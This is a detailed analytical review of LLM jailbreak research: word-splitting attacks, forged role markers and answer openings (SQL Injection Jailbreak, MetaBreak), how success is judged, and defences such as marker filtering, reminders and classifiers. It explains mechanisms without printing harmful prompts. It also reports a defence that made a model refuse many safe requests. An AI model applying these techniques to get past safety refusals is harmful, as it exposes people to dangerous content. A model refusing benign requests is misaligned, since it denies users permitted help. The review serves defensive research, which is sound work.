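A further experiment changed one word per attempt, either a safety-critical word or a neutral one, in 200 requests. After up to 200 attempts per request, changing safety-critical words had a higher success rate than changing neutral ones on all six models tested, by 16 to 28 percentage points. On Llama 3.1, the rates were 40.9% for safety-critical words and 13.3% for neutral ones.

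Those figures come from a keyword judge. When Gemini judged the answers for harm, the advantage remained on four models, disappeared on Mistral and slightly reversed on the largest Qwen model. Part of the keyword result may therefore come from changes that make the harmful word unreadable. The model may then answer some other, harmless question, which a keyword judge will count as a success.

The same problem affects the claim that models understand split words but haven't learned to refuse them. When the researchers showed five models 20 split words and asked what each one referred to, the models identified between 30% and 60% of them. The models clearly understand some split words, but all except the better Qwen missed more than half. Some of the lost refusals probably occur because the model doesn't understand the split word.

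Letting a model reason before it answers provides better evidence. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 often wrote out the intended word in full and then refused, and the attack's successes fell from 11 of 200 requests (5.5%) to three (1.5%). Those numbers are small, but the written reasoning shows the model turning the fragments back into a familiar word before refusing, as the theory predicts. Reasoning also gives a model more chance to notice harm of any kind, so restoring the word may not fully explain the drop.

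### Where the missing refusals come from

The theory also needs refusal training to be the source of the signal that splitting disrupts. To check this, Li, Wu and Liu compared three chat models with their base models on the same 50 requests, with no words split. The average gaps were:

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.8 | 15.7 |
| Mistral | 2.6 | 9.0 |

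So most of the gap comes from training after the base model. This doesn't fully rule out the rival explanation that rare fragments simply have weak associations from the model's original training, although the researchers say it does. Refusal training could create the signal, and weak associations could still prevent a split word from triggering it. To separate the two explanations, one would need to find split words that a model understands perfectly and test whether it still fails to refuse them.

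Li, Wu and Liu then searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately split or disguised requests. Makers of chat models rarely publish their training data, so public datasets have to stand in for it. The search was also less reliable on lightly altered text. In a test on artificial examples, it caught all those with ten inserted spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. Li, Wu and Liu argue that effective attacks use ten or more, but their showcase example needed only eight. The search could therefore have missed lightly split requests in the data.

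Even if the training data lacks such examples, that may be only part of the cause. Adding split requests to the training did make some models refuse more of them, but mostly because those models refused more requests in general, including harmless ones.

The experiments inside the models are harder to interpret. Li, Wu and Liu calculated how much each layer adds to the gap. Most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few in roughly the last 30% of the network outweighed them and produced a refusal. In Qwen 3, one late layer alone contributed 53 points. The calculation accounts for only 65–87% of the gap because it leaves out some interactions between layers.

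The researchers also ran each model on a split request while replacing its internal state at one layer with the state from the unsplit version. If this narrows the gap, the replacement state contained something that splitting had damaged. They conclude that the disruption is concentrated in the late layers. But on four of the five models, the two layers that restored most of the gap came before the late group, often near the middle of the network. The results suggest that the damage starts earlier and becomes visible when the late layers determine the first word. The exact layers are uncertain because there were only 20 requests per model and the margins of error were roughly 16 to 21 percentage points.

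Attention doesn't provide a simple explanation either. After the splitting, the last position before the answer paid less attention to the safety-critical words on the Qwen and Gemma models but more on Llama and Mistral, yet the gap collapsed on all of them. In the earlier experiment with a suffix of odd characters, the model seemed to pay less attention to the harmful word, but these results show that the gap can collapse without that.

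The 48% figure for harmful answers may not apply to larger models, because all five main models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and only one of the tests included a much larger one. The figure is also approximate because it depends on the judge. When three model judges rated the same answers from versions of Llama 3.1, the success rates they reported differed by as much as 18 percentage points, although they ranked the versions in the same order.

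### Why copied markers need another explanation

SQL Injection Jailbreak leaves every word whole. If split words were the only way to lose the refusal signal, the attack should do nothing.

Yet it seems to have much the same effect on the first word of the answer. For one successful prompt on Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the model's usual refusal opening had a probability of 0.0025. They didn't report this probability for the same request without the attack, but Llama 2 refuses nearly all such requests when asked directly. An attacker can apparently make a refusal improbable without changing any words in the request.

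Both attacks produce input unlike the examples in refusal training, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Splitting the words of a request keeps its familiar content but produces unfamiliar tokens. When copied markers follow a request, the words are familiar but their arrangement is not, because an answer seems to begin before the user's turn has ended.

Changing only the arrangement of a prompt can shift the logit gap a little. When Li, Wu and Liu wrapped requests in the chat template for the Qwen 2.5 base model without changing their wording, the average gap fell from 1.6 to −0.3. They attribute this to the base model not being used to the template. But the same change made no difference on the other two base models, and the shift is small compared with the gaps in chat models.

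Saying that an input is unlike the training data explains little by itself, because most strange input doesn't defeat refusals. In every model tested, more than three-quarters of the letter swaps had little effect on the gap. To defeat a refusal, strange input has to affect something the refusal depends on. For split words, that is probably the model's recognition of the harmful word. For copied markers, it is more likely the text just before the answer, where the model turns recognition into a refusal.

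An experimenter could test the two explanations by measuring the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and the logit gap at the real answer marker, using the same model and requests. Splitting a word should weaken the signal and therefore lower the gap. Copied markers should also lower the gap, but they come too late to weaken the signal. If the gap stayed high in successful copied-marker attacks, the model would probably be continuing the forged answer without choosing a new opening, and comparing "Sorry" with "Sure" would not reveal the attack's effect.

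## Which models were affected, and how success was measured

SQL Injection Jailbreak succeeded on more than 90% of AdvBench requests with each of the five open models that Zhao and colleagues tested. All five models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model all 520 AdvBench requests, first on their own and then inside the attack. The table shows percentage success rates, average harmful scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the time needed to prepare one prompt.

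| Model | Request alone, keyword judge | Request alone, model judge | Attack, keyword judge | Attack, model judge | Harmful score, alone | Harmful score, attack | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2.5 | 5.6 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 1.17 | 4.69 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 1.03 | 4.58 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 97.9 | 95.2 | 1.25 | 4.63 | 3.9 |
| Mistral | 87.1 | 55.2 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 3.02 | 4.76 | 2.6 |
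| DeepSeek | 6.0 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 1.22 | 4.75 | 2.7 |

Four of the models refused almost every direct request but rarely refused under the attack. Mistral's model rarely refused even direct requests, so its 99.6% success rate is weak evidence that the attack works.

Zhao and colleagues left out the step that feeds an unfinished answer back to the model, so these rates don't depend on the extra access that step requires.

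The strongest rival in their comparison was ReNeLLM, which disguises requests as tasks such as completing code. According to the model judge, ReNeLLM succeeded more often on three of the five models and SQL Injection Jailbreak on the other two, never by more than 3.3 percentage points. ReNeLLM was clearly slower, taking between 17 and 133 seconds to prepare a prompt. Zhao and colleagues also claim that their attack had higher harmful scores than every rival except on Llama 3.1, but in their table the standard version of the attack scores highest only on Llama 2.

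The paper suggests that its attack may trade some answer quality for its high success rate. On Llama 3.1, successful answers had an average harmful score of 4.84 under AutoDAN, a jailbreak that evolves its prompts by trial and selection, and 4.42 under the paper's attack. But AutoDAN succeeded on only 64% of the 50 requests in that test, probably the easier ones. The 4.42 average covers all 50, so the difference may come from the requests rather than the quality of the answers.

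### What the two judges counted

The keyword judge classified 87.1% of Mistral's answers to direct requests as successes, but the model judge classified only 55.2% as successes. At least 31.9% of the answers therefore contained none of the listed refusal phrases but were not harmful according to the model judge.

For AutoDAN on Vicuna, by contrast, the keyword judge gave a lower success rate (76.7%) than the model judge (91.5%), so at least 14.8% of the answers contained both a refusal phrase and something harmful.

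For SQL Injection Jailbreak, the two judges' results never differed by more than four points. This agreement is reassuring, although the model judge had a low threshold for counting an attack as successful. It also read each request alongside the answer, so it might have flagged some answers only because the request was harmful. This evidently didn't happen often, since it flagged only 0.4% of Llama 2's answers to direct requests.

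The keyword judge is weaker evidence here because the attack partly selects for what that judge measures. After each attempt, the attacker's program checks the start of the answer for two refusal phrases, both on the keyword judge's list, and tries again if it finds one. The direct request gets only one attempt, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test rewording it several times without markers.

They also cut every answer off at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. An attempt still counted as a success if the model would have begun to refuse after that point. The limit could also hide harmful details that would have come later, especially because the markers that the pattern rule requires use up some of the tokens.

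### The best of six variants

The paper's figures closest to 100% come from a "plus" version of the attack. For each request, Zhao and colleagues ran six variants that differed in how they wrote the list number, then kept the answer with the highest harmful score. On HEx-PHI, with 300 requests in ten categories, the success rates in per cent were:

| Model | Request alone | Standard version | Range of the six variants | Best of six |
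|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 17.3 | 98.7 | 98.3–99.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 2.3 | 91.0 | 80.3–91.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.0 | 96.0 | 94.7–96.7 | 100 |
| Mistral | 77.3 | 97.3 | 97.3–98.3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 19.3 | 94.3 | 94.3–96.7 | 99.7 |

Keeping the best of several attempts raises a success rate quickly. If each variant worked with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one of the six would work with probability

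$$1-(1-p)^6.$$

If six variants each succeeded independently with probability $p = 0.8$, at least one would succeed on 99.99% of requests. Each variant succeeded on Llama 2 at least 80% of the time, yet all six failed on five of the 300 requests. This suggests that the failures cluster on particular requests that Llama 2 refuses in any variant.

Llama 2's average harmful score across the six variants was 2.38 on requests for hateful, harassing or violent content, compared with about 4 in the other categories. Keeping only the best answer raised the 2.38 to 3.97.

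Choosing the highest-scoring of six answers also inflates the average harmful score, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings contain some random error and the highest rating tends to be one that the error raised. On Llama 2, the single variants averaged between 3.79 and 4.21 on HEx-PHI, and the best of six averaged 4.71. Part of that increase would appear even if all six answers were equally harmful.

The reported preparation time for the plus version is too short to cover all six prompts. It is 3.7 seconds per request for Vicuna on AdvBench, but preparing six prompts at the standard version's 2.5 seconds each would take about 15 seconds.

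A real attacker can also try six variants, so the plus figures aren't unrealistic. They measure what a persistent attacker who can rank the answers can achieve, while the standard figures are closer to the results of a single variant.

### Closed models

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI and Doubao models on only 50 AdvBench requests and reported success rates from the keyword judge alone. The OpenAI figures below are for the slightly altered copy of the marker. For Doubao, they used the marker from DeepSeek's model, which they found by experiment to work.

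| Model | Request alone (%) | Attack (%) | Harmful score, alone | Harmful score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 100 | 2.12 | 4.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 82 | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 70 | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| Doubao-pro | 0 | 94 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 0 | 92 | 1.00 | 4.10 |

The test used too few requests to establish whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o-mini is more resistant. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 56% to 81% for GPT-4 and from about 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

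The harmful scores near 3.2 for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are well below the scores of about 4.6 to 4.8 on the open models. Refusals account for some of this, because they pull the average down. If every failed attempt scored the minimum of 1, the average score $h$ of the successful ones follows from the success rate $s$ and the overall average $m$:

$$m = s\,h + (1-s)\times 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{m-(1-s)}{s}.$$

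This gives about 4.1 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 4.9 for GPT-3.5. So even without the refusals, the answers from the two newer OpenAI models were less harmful on average. (GPT-4o-mini assigned all these scores, including those for its own answers.)

Two of the paper's sample answers show a milder kind of "success". In one, GPT-4o-mini keeps to the numbered format but mostly lists warnings, legal restrictions and advice to consult textbooks. In the other, GPT-4 treats the request as a scene in a novel and recommends keeping the technical details vague. Although neither answer contains a refusal phrase from the list, they wouldn't be much use to someone who wanted to carry out the request.

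### Larger models and a retest of earlier attacks

MetaBreak, the attack that repeats answer markers inside a short forged opening, also worked on larger open models, though less often. Zhu and colleagues ran it on four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They used the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, a test collection covering 44 topics, and a model judge supplied with that collection. They also retested both versions of ChatBug and Virtual Context, and compared all of these with two jailbreaks that work through wording. PAP rewrites requests persuasively, and GPTFuzzer searches for effective prompts by random variation. The success rates, in per cent, were:

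| Attack | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 31.6 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 37.7 | 28.0 |
| ChatBug, format mismatch | 32.3 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| ChatBug, message overflow | 30.2 | 37.7 | 10.2 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Virtual Context | 29.8 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 58.6 | 34.7 |
| PAP | 60.9 | 71.1 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 67.7 | 62.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
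| MetaBreak | 87.3 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 62.0 |

The 28.0% for direct requests is high partly because some of the topics are mild. Llama 3.3 complied with every direct request on religion, a topic that includes writing a Facebook post praising one faith. Some of MetaBreak's clearest advantages were also on milder topics, such as legal advice and false advertising. For a request to write a lease contract, MetaBreak got Llama 3.3 to write the lease, while GPTFuzzer got instructions for writing one, which the judge counted as a failure. PAP did especially well on more serious topics, including fraud and breaking into computer systems.

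To account for the different starting points, one can divide an attack's gain in success rate by the largest gain possible. If $d$ is the success rate of direct requests and $a$ is the rate with the attack, this share is $(a-d)/(1-d)$. For MetaBreak, it is 81% on Llama 3.3 but only 19% on Qwen 2.5, and 47% when calculated from the average rates.

Adding MetaBreak's markers and opening to the other two jailbreaks raised PAP's average success rate from 56.8% to 81.1% and GPTFuzzer's from 61.6% to 81.8%. The gain appeared on all four models, so the forged answer evidently adds to the effect of clever wording.

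The older marker attacks did little better than asking directly, although their original results had been strong. Jiang and colleagues reported success rates of 84.2% on Llama 3 and 83.8% on Mistral for message overflow with a short stock opening. They measured success with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

Much of the difference for message overflow comes from the hosting software. In the original attack, nothing followed the forged opening. Zhu and colleagues ran the models on an Ollama server, which, like a hosted service, adds a real answer marker after the user's text. Their 29.0% measures what an ordinary user of a hosted service could achieve. It doesn't contradict the original result, which applies to someone who controls the whole input.

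This explanation doesn't work for format mismatch, in which the attacker changes or omits the role markers. Zhu and colleagues tested format mismatch through an interface that adds no template, and it still did slightly worse than a direct request. They think newer models have been trained so much on their templates that a missing marker no longer confuses them. That is plausible, but the requests and the judge had also changed. Zhu and colleagues add that most commercial services have withdrawn the interface this attack needs.

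The retest of Virtual Context covers only part of the original claim. Zhou and colleagues' main result was an improvement of about 40% from adding the forged context to other jailbreaks, but Zhu and colleagues tested the forged context alone. They prompted the model to reassemble a disguised conversation and then continue it.

Zhu and colleagues read a sample of answers to 44 requests to see where this failed. Qwen 2.5 refused or failed to follow the instruction in 91% of cases. Llama 3.3 reassembled the text in 89% of cases but never continued from the forged opening, apparently because it treated the opening as part of the user's question. Only Phi-4 regularly continued from it, in about half of the cases. Virtual Context also raised the success rate most on Phi-4.

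### Hosted chatbots and developers' interfaces

Zhu and colleagues then attacked models that they didn't host themselves. They attacked five open models on the chatbot platforms Poe and HuggingChat by typing the markers into the message box. A check with a small Llama model had indicated that neither platform removed typed markers. They also attacked GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 through the application programming interfaces (APIs) of OpenAI and Anthropic, which let developers' programs send requests to the models.

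| Model | How the attack reached it | Request alone (%) | MetaBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Typed markers | 13.6 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | Typed markers | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Typed markers | 21.4 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 2 | Typed markers | 14.3 | 47.5 |
| Phi-4 | Typed markers | 21.4 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Role-labelled messages | 23.4 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Role-labelled messages | 23.6 | 59.1 |
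| Average | | 22.3 | 59.8 |

The average success rates are close to those from the laboratory, and Zhu and colleagues call the results consistent. But the rate for Phi-4 fell from 69.8% to 39.8% online, and the rate for Llama 3.3 fell from 87.3% to 71.8%. Zhu and colleagues had compressed Llama 3.3 to fit their own machine, which might explain some of its change, but they hadn't compressed Phi-4 in this way. The platforms may also have added system prompts or filters that outsiders can't see.

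The last two models were exposed in a different way, through their APIs. A developer's program sends the API a list of messages, each labelled with the role it is supposed to come from, and the provider's server adds the role markers. Zhu and colleagues labelled pieces of the forged opening as the model's own earlier messages, so the server added genuine markers to them. The researchers typed no markers themselves and didn't need to know what the markers were.

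A filter that looks for typed markers would find nothing in such a request. The interface accepts past answers because a developer's program has to send the earlier turns of a conversation with each request, but this also lets the program send answers the model never gave.

These two results are therefore not evidence that someone could do the same in the ordinary chat windows for GPT-4.1 or Claude. Zhu and colleagues say their attack can't target chatbots based on proprietary models, because the attacker doesn't know the markers. But Zhao and colleagues had some success on GPT-4 and Doubao without being sure of the markers.

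Copying markers also wasn't always the most effective method. On GPT-4.1, PAP succeeded on 67.5% of the requests, 12 percentage points more than MetaBreak, but on Claude Opus 4 it succeeded on only 38.4%, about 21 points less.

### How often the judge was wrong

Zhu and colleagues checked their judge by hand. For each attack, they read 25 answers that the judge had counted as successes and 25 that it had counted as failures. With $s$ for the reported success rate, $f$ for the share of reported successes that were wrong and $u$ for the share of reported failures that were really successes, a corrected rate is

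$$s(1-f) + (1-s)\,u.$$

Applying this to the laboratory averages gives:

| Attack | Reported rate (%) | Wrong successes out of 25 | Missed successes out of 25 | Corrected rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBreak | 62.0 | 4 | 5 | 59.7 |
| GPTFuzzer | 61.6 | 5 | 2 | 52.4 |
| PAP | 56.8 | 10 | 0 | 34.1 |
| Virtual Context | 34.7 | 6 | 0 | 26.4 |
| ChatBug, message overflow | 29.0 | 5 | 0 | 23.2 |
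| ChatBug, format mismatch | 25.6 | 0 | 0 | 25.6 |

The judge's 62.0% success rate for MetaBreak is a slight overestimate, because wrongly counted successes raise it by 9.9 points and missed successes lower it by 7.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge underestimated MetaBreak, since it missed five successes and wrongly counted only four. But the judge counted more successes than failures overall, so each error among the counted successes affects the rate more.

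These corrections are rough. If one more of MetaBreak's 25 successes were found to be wrong, its corrected rate would fall by 2.5 points. Nobody checked the judge on direct requests, so the 28.0% baseline is uncorrected. PAP's large drop is probably real, though. PAP softens a request to avoid a refusal, and the model often answers the softer request, which the judge wrongly counted as help with the original.

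The judge missed some successful jailbreaks in which the answer began with harmful content but ended with a refusal or a lecture. It seems to have given the ending too much weight.

Other judges' results differ even more. When Jiang and colleagues tried message overflow with the stock opening on Claude 2.1, the success rate was 33.5% by a refusal-phrase test and 8.5% by Llama Guard 2. On Llama 2, they combined the same attack with ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of typed characters. The refusal-phrase test counted every answer as a success, while Llama Guard 2 counted fewer than 16%.

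### Comparing the two papers

MetaBreak's 62.0% and the 92.9–98.5% that a model judge gave SQL Injection Jailbreak don't show which attack is stronger. The two research teams measured different things:

| | SQL Injection Jailbreak | MetaBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open models in the main test | Five, with 7–8 billion parameters | Four, with 14–72 billion parameters |
| Requests | 520, openly harmful | 440, from mild to severe |
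| Attempts per request | Several, until the model stops refusing | One |
| What the model judge looked for | Any potentially harmful content | Substantial help with the request |

The retries and the broader question both raise the first attack's success rate. An answer that starts with a little harmful material and then switches to safety advice could count as a success in one paper and a failure in the other.

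*JailMeter* (2026) proposes a more careful judge and attributes unreliable success rates mainly to inconsistent criteria and distracting material in the answers. Its criterion is stricter than that of Zhao and colleagues, because an answer must both reflect the harmful intent and completely answer the original question. The judge agreed with human labels 97% of the time on the researchers' own test set. Nobody seems to have applied it to either of these attacks.

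Llama 3.1 is the closest match between the models tested in the two papers. SQL Injection Jailbreak succeeded on 95.2% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter version, according to the model judge, and MetaBreak succeeded on 94.1% of requests to the hosted 405-billion-parameter version. Given all the other differences, the similar numbers may be a coincidence, but MetaBreak's result shows that size alone doesn't protect a model.

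### Newer models

A limited search of research papers found no independent replication of SQL Injection Jailbreak and no test of it on a model released in 2026. MetaBreak, a different attack, supports the general idea that a copied marker and a forged opening can defeat refusals. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 when these were their makers' latest models, but both companies have since released newer ones. Without a direct test, it is unknown whether current models are vulnerable.

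The more recent experiments with forged roles mostly concern prompt injection. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tested Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS and Llama 3.1 with instructions planted in a tool's output. It avoided some of the problems above by running every version of the attack on the same cases, giving the models enough room to finish most answers, and comparing versions only within the same model. A similar experiment with harmful requests would be much easier to interpret than the existing jailbreak results.

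A model's age doesn't predict how well it resists forged roles. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) measured how often they made a model abandon its task and print a string chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% with GPT-4o mini, 96% with the newer GPT-4.1 mini and 0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. No model printed the string without an attack. Printing a string is harmless, so these rates don't apply to jailbreaks, but they show that results on older models can't be assumed to hold for newer ones.

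## Defences that change or screen the prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can still control what reaches it. The operator's software can remove role markers from the user's message, add text, block messages that look harmful, or send the model several altered copies of a message and compare the answers.

### Removing markers from user text

Copied markers are easy to filter because a template contains only a few marker strings, the operator knows them all, and the strings for reserved tokens almost never occur in ordinary messages. The filter also runs before the model, in conventional software that always gives the same result for the same input.

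Software that finds a marker in a message can reject the message, delete the marker or encode the marker as ordinary text. Rejecting the message would block a programmer who wants help with a chat template, and deleting the marker would remove part of the programmer's question. Encoding the marker as ordinary text does honest users the least harm, because it keeps the whole message and only prevents the marker from becoming its reserved token ID.

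OpenAI seems to have rejected prompts containing copied role markers on some of its models. Zhao and colleagues observed that a message with an exact copy of the marker might end the call with a warning. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, attacks with exact copies succeeded less often than direct requests, but GPT-4 showed no sign of a filter.

Zhu and colleagues found that filters for exact strings or reserved tokens give limited protection, because a model can also respond to text that only resembles a role marker.

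Even a filter that removed every role marker would leave the forged opening in place. Removing markers should therefore help most against attacks with a short stock opening, such as MetaBreak, and may help less against SQL Injection Jailbreak, which uses a longer, tailored opening. Removing markers is also impractical on Vicuna and DeepSeek because their markers are everyday words.

The survey of 256 tokenisers found that much of the common software still lets typed markers through by default. Mistral's own library is an exception.

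Providers have also restricted what developers can send. They have generally withdrawn raw-text interfaces, and Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled answers in February 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Refusing prefilled answers blocks attacks that end the input with a forged start to the model's answer, but not attacks that put one inside the user's message.

### Four defences against SQL Injection Jailbreak

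Zhao and colleagues tested their attack against four existing defences, using 50 AdvBench requests. In-context defence (ICD) puts an example of the model refusing a harmful request before the user's message. Self-Reminder tells the model to behave responsibly, both in the system prompt and after the user's message. RA-LLM makes several copies of the message, deletes random parts of each, and rejects the request if the model refuses too many of the shortened copies.

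SafeDecoding leaves the prompt alone. It adjusts the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of the answer, using a second copy of the model that has had extra refusal training. The attack's success rates, in per cent according to the keyword judge, were:

| Model | No defence | ICD | SafeDecoding | RA-LLM | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 88 | 68 | 55 | 0 |
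| Llama 3.1 | 100 | 76 | 18 | 35 | 4 |
| Mistral | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 92 | 78 | 43 | 10 |

Self-Reminder did best on every model, although on Mistral it stopped only one request in 50. The harmful scores are consistent with the keyword judge's results. On Llama 2, every answer under Self-Reminder got the lowest score, 1, while on Mistral the average was 4.78, compared with 4.76 without a defence.

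(Three of the RA-LLM figures can't be shares of 50 requests, because with 50 requests every rate is an even number. Zhao and colleagues must have calculated that column differently or used a different number of requests.)

ICD did worst, perhaps because its example of a refusal comes before the user's message, while the jailbreak's forged example of compliance comes after the request, much closer to the answer.

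The sentences that Self-Reminder adds after the user's message come between the forged opening and the real answer marker. They might therefore protect the model both by telling it to refuse harmful requests and by interrupting the forged answer with text that doesn't belong there. Replacing the reminder with a neutral sentence of the same length would separate the two effects. Zhao and colleagues didn't do this, but another of their tests gives some evidence.

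### Self-Reminder-Key

A reminder is fixed text that the model processes along with everything else, so a user can often get the model to repeat it. An attacker who knows the wording can then adapt the prompt to it. Self-Reminder-Key is meant to prevent this by adding five random tokens after the reminder. With $T_{es}$ for the reminder in the system prompt, $T_{eu}$ for the one after the user's message and $K$ for the random tokens, the input becomes

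$$T_s + T_{es} + T_{up} + T_u + T_{eu} + K + T_{ap}.$$

The defender's software draws five numbers with a random number generator that depends on the defender's key, then looks up the token for each number in the model's vocabulary to form the string $K$. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{22}$ different strings, too many for an attacker to guess the right one. The software also draws new tokens for each round of the conversation, so if the model repeats $K$ in an answer, the string is out of date by the time an attacker can use it.

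Zhao and colleagues compared the attack after a reminder leaked, with and without the key. The table gives success rates in per cent and also repeats the results for a reminder that hasn't leaked.

| Model | Request alone, no attack | Reminder not leaked | Reminder leaked | Leaked, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4 | 94 | 2 |
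| Mistral | 88 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 10 | 92 | 92 |

After the leak, the model still received the same reminder in the same place, yet the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 0% to 86%. So the instruction to behave responsibly can't have been enough to hold the rate at zero. The reminder probably also worked by interrupting the forged answer, until the attacker could allow for the interruption. (Another possibility is that the adapted prompt leads the model to disregard the reminder.)

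However, the leaked reminder did reduce harm on Llama 2, where the average harmful score was 2.76, compared with 4.88 without any defence. If every failed attempt scored 1, the successful ones averaged about 3.0. The attack still got answers without refusal phrases, but they were much milder.

On the two Llama models, the key returned the success rate to about its level before the leak. The key's five meaningless tokens carry no instruction, so this result also suggests that interruption matters on these models.

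The key had no effect on the attack's success rate against the other three models. Mistral's result is the easiest to explain, because disrupting the attack can't make a model refuse requests it would have answered without the attack.

Zhao and colleagues say the key works on models with stronger safety alignment, but this doesn't explain the result for Vicuna. When asked directly, Vicuna complied with only 2% of the requests, fewer than Llama 3.1 did. DeepSeek also refuses harmful requests under ordinary conditions.

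A better explanation may be that the attack depends less on the forged answer in these two models. In the component tests, they complied with about half of the requests when the prompt contained no forged opening or list number, while the Llama models complied with almost none. If the rest of the prompt already weakens refusals, interrupting the forged answer won't fully restore them.

That does not explain why the reminder alone held the attack to 10% success on DeepSeek before the leak. Perhaps it takes a whole unexpected sentence, not just five unexpected tokens, to interrupt the forged answer. Testing longer random strings, and random strings without any reminder, would show whether this is right.

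### Classifiers that screen requests

An operator can also pass each message to a second model and, if that model judges the message harmful, send a standard refusal in place of the chat model's answer. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, in this role.

The attack in these tests broke up words rather than copying markers. It tried up to 200 randomly altered versions of each of 200 harmful requests. To measure the cost to honest users, Li, Wu and Liu used 250 safe requests from XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a running computer program. The results on Llama 3.1 were:

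| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Safe requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Self-Reminder | 11.0 | 25.6 |

Llama Guard 3 and Self-Reminder differ by only two successful attacks out of 200 requests, well within the disagreement between judges. The difference in refusals of safe requests is much clearer. Llama Guard 3 led to two more than no defence, and Self-Reminder led to 46 more. On Mistral, Llama Guard 3 cut successful attacks from 35% to 7% and raised refusals of safe requests only from 11.2% to 12%.

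This version of Self-Reminder changed only the system prompt, so it couldn't interrupt anything after the user's message. Its effect must have come from making the model more cautious, which would explain why the model refused so many more safe requests. Zhao and colleagues tested their defences only on harmful requests, so Self-Reminder may also have made the Llama models refuse more safe requests, despite its excellent results.

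Llama Guard 3 flagged about 95% of the inputs it screened. If it missed 5% of the altered requests, an attacker with 200 versions of a request would get ten past it on average. Yet only 10% of requests succeeded on Llama 3.1. Either the misses were concentrated on a few requests, or most of the versions that got through didn't work on the chat model. An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a classifier that rarely makes mistakes, so operators should also count repeated attempts.

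The classifier, Llama Guard 3, has 8 billion parameters, as many as the Llama model it was protecting, so running it roughly doubles the memory required. With a much larger chat model, the relative increase would be small.

SQL Injection Jailbreak should in principle be easier to screen than attacks that split words, because the harmful request stays whole. But a guard model has its own chat template, so the operator has to encode the user's text as carefully for the guard as for the main model. Otherwise, a role marker typed by the user could affect both models.

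### Restoring the spelling

If split or misspelt words weaken refusals, software could repair them before the model processes the message. Li, Wu and Liu tried this on requests where altered spelling had reversed the logit gap. They then counted how often the repair brought the refusal signal back, in per cent:

| Alteration | Qwen 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
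| Digits for letters | 77 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Odd capitals | 75 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Inserted spaces | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Several together | 55 | 44 | 45 | 100 | 71 |

The figures for digits on Llama 3.1, and for spaces on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, each come from three cases or fewer. The failure on inserted spaces is therefore well supported only for the other three models.

Simple rules can change capitals to lowercase, or a digit inside a word back to the letter it resembles. Inserted spaces are harder to fix because the program has to identify which spaces don't belong. "Te apot" is easy for a person to correct, but "a part" and "apart" are both correct English. A spelling model that uses context could probably do better than fixed rules, but it might change what honest users meant.

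Repairing the spelling does nothing against a forged opening, which is normally spelt correctly.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM takes the opposite approach and deliberately damages the prompt. Robey and colleagues designed it against jailbreaks such as GCG, whose strings of odd characters tend to stop working when a few characters change. The software makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. If random changes break the attack on a single copy with probability $\alpha$, independently for each copy, then at least half of $N$ copies resist with probability

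$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.7$, the vote has about a 95% chance of blocking the attack. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the chance falls to 15%, half that of a single altered copy. In the original tests, changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1% for two of the methods of altering the text.

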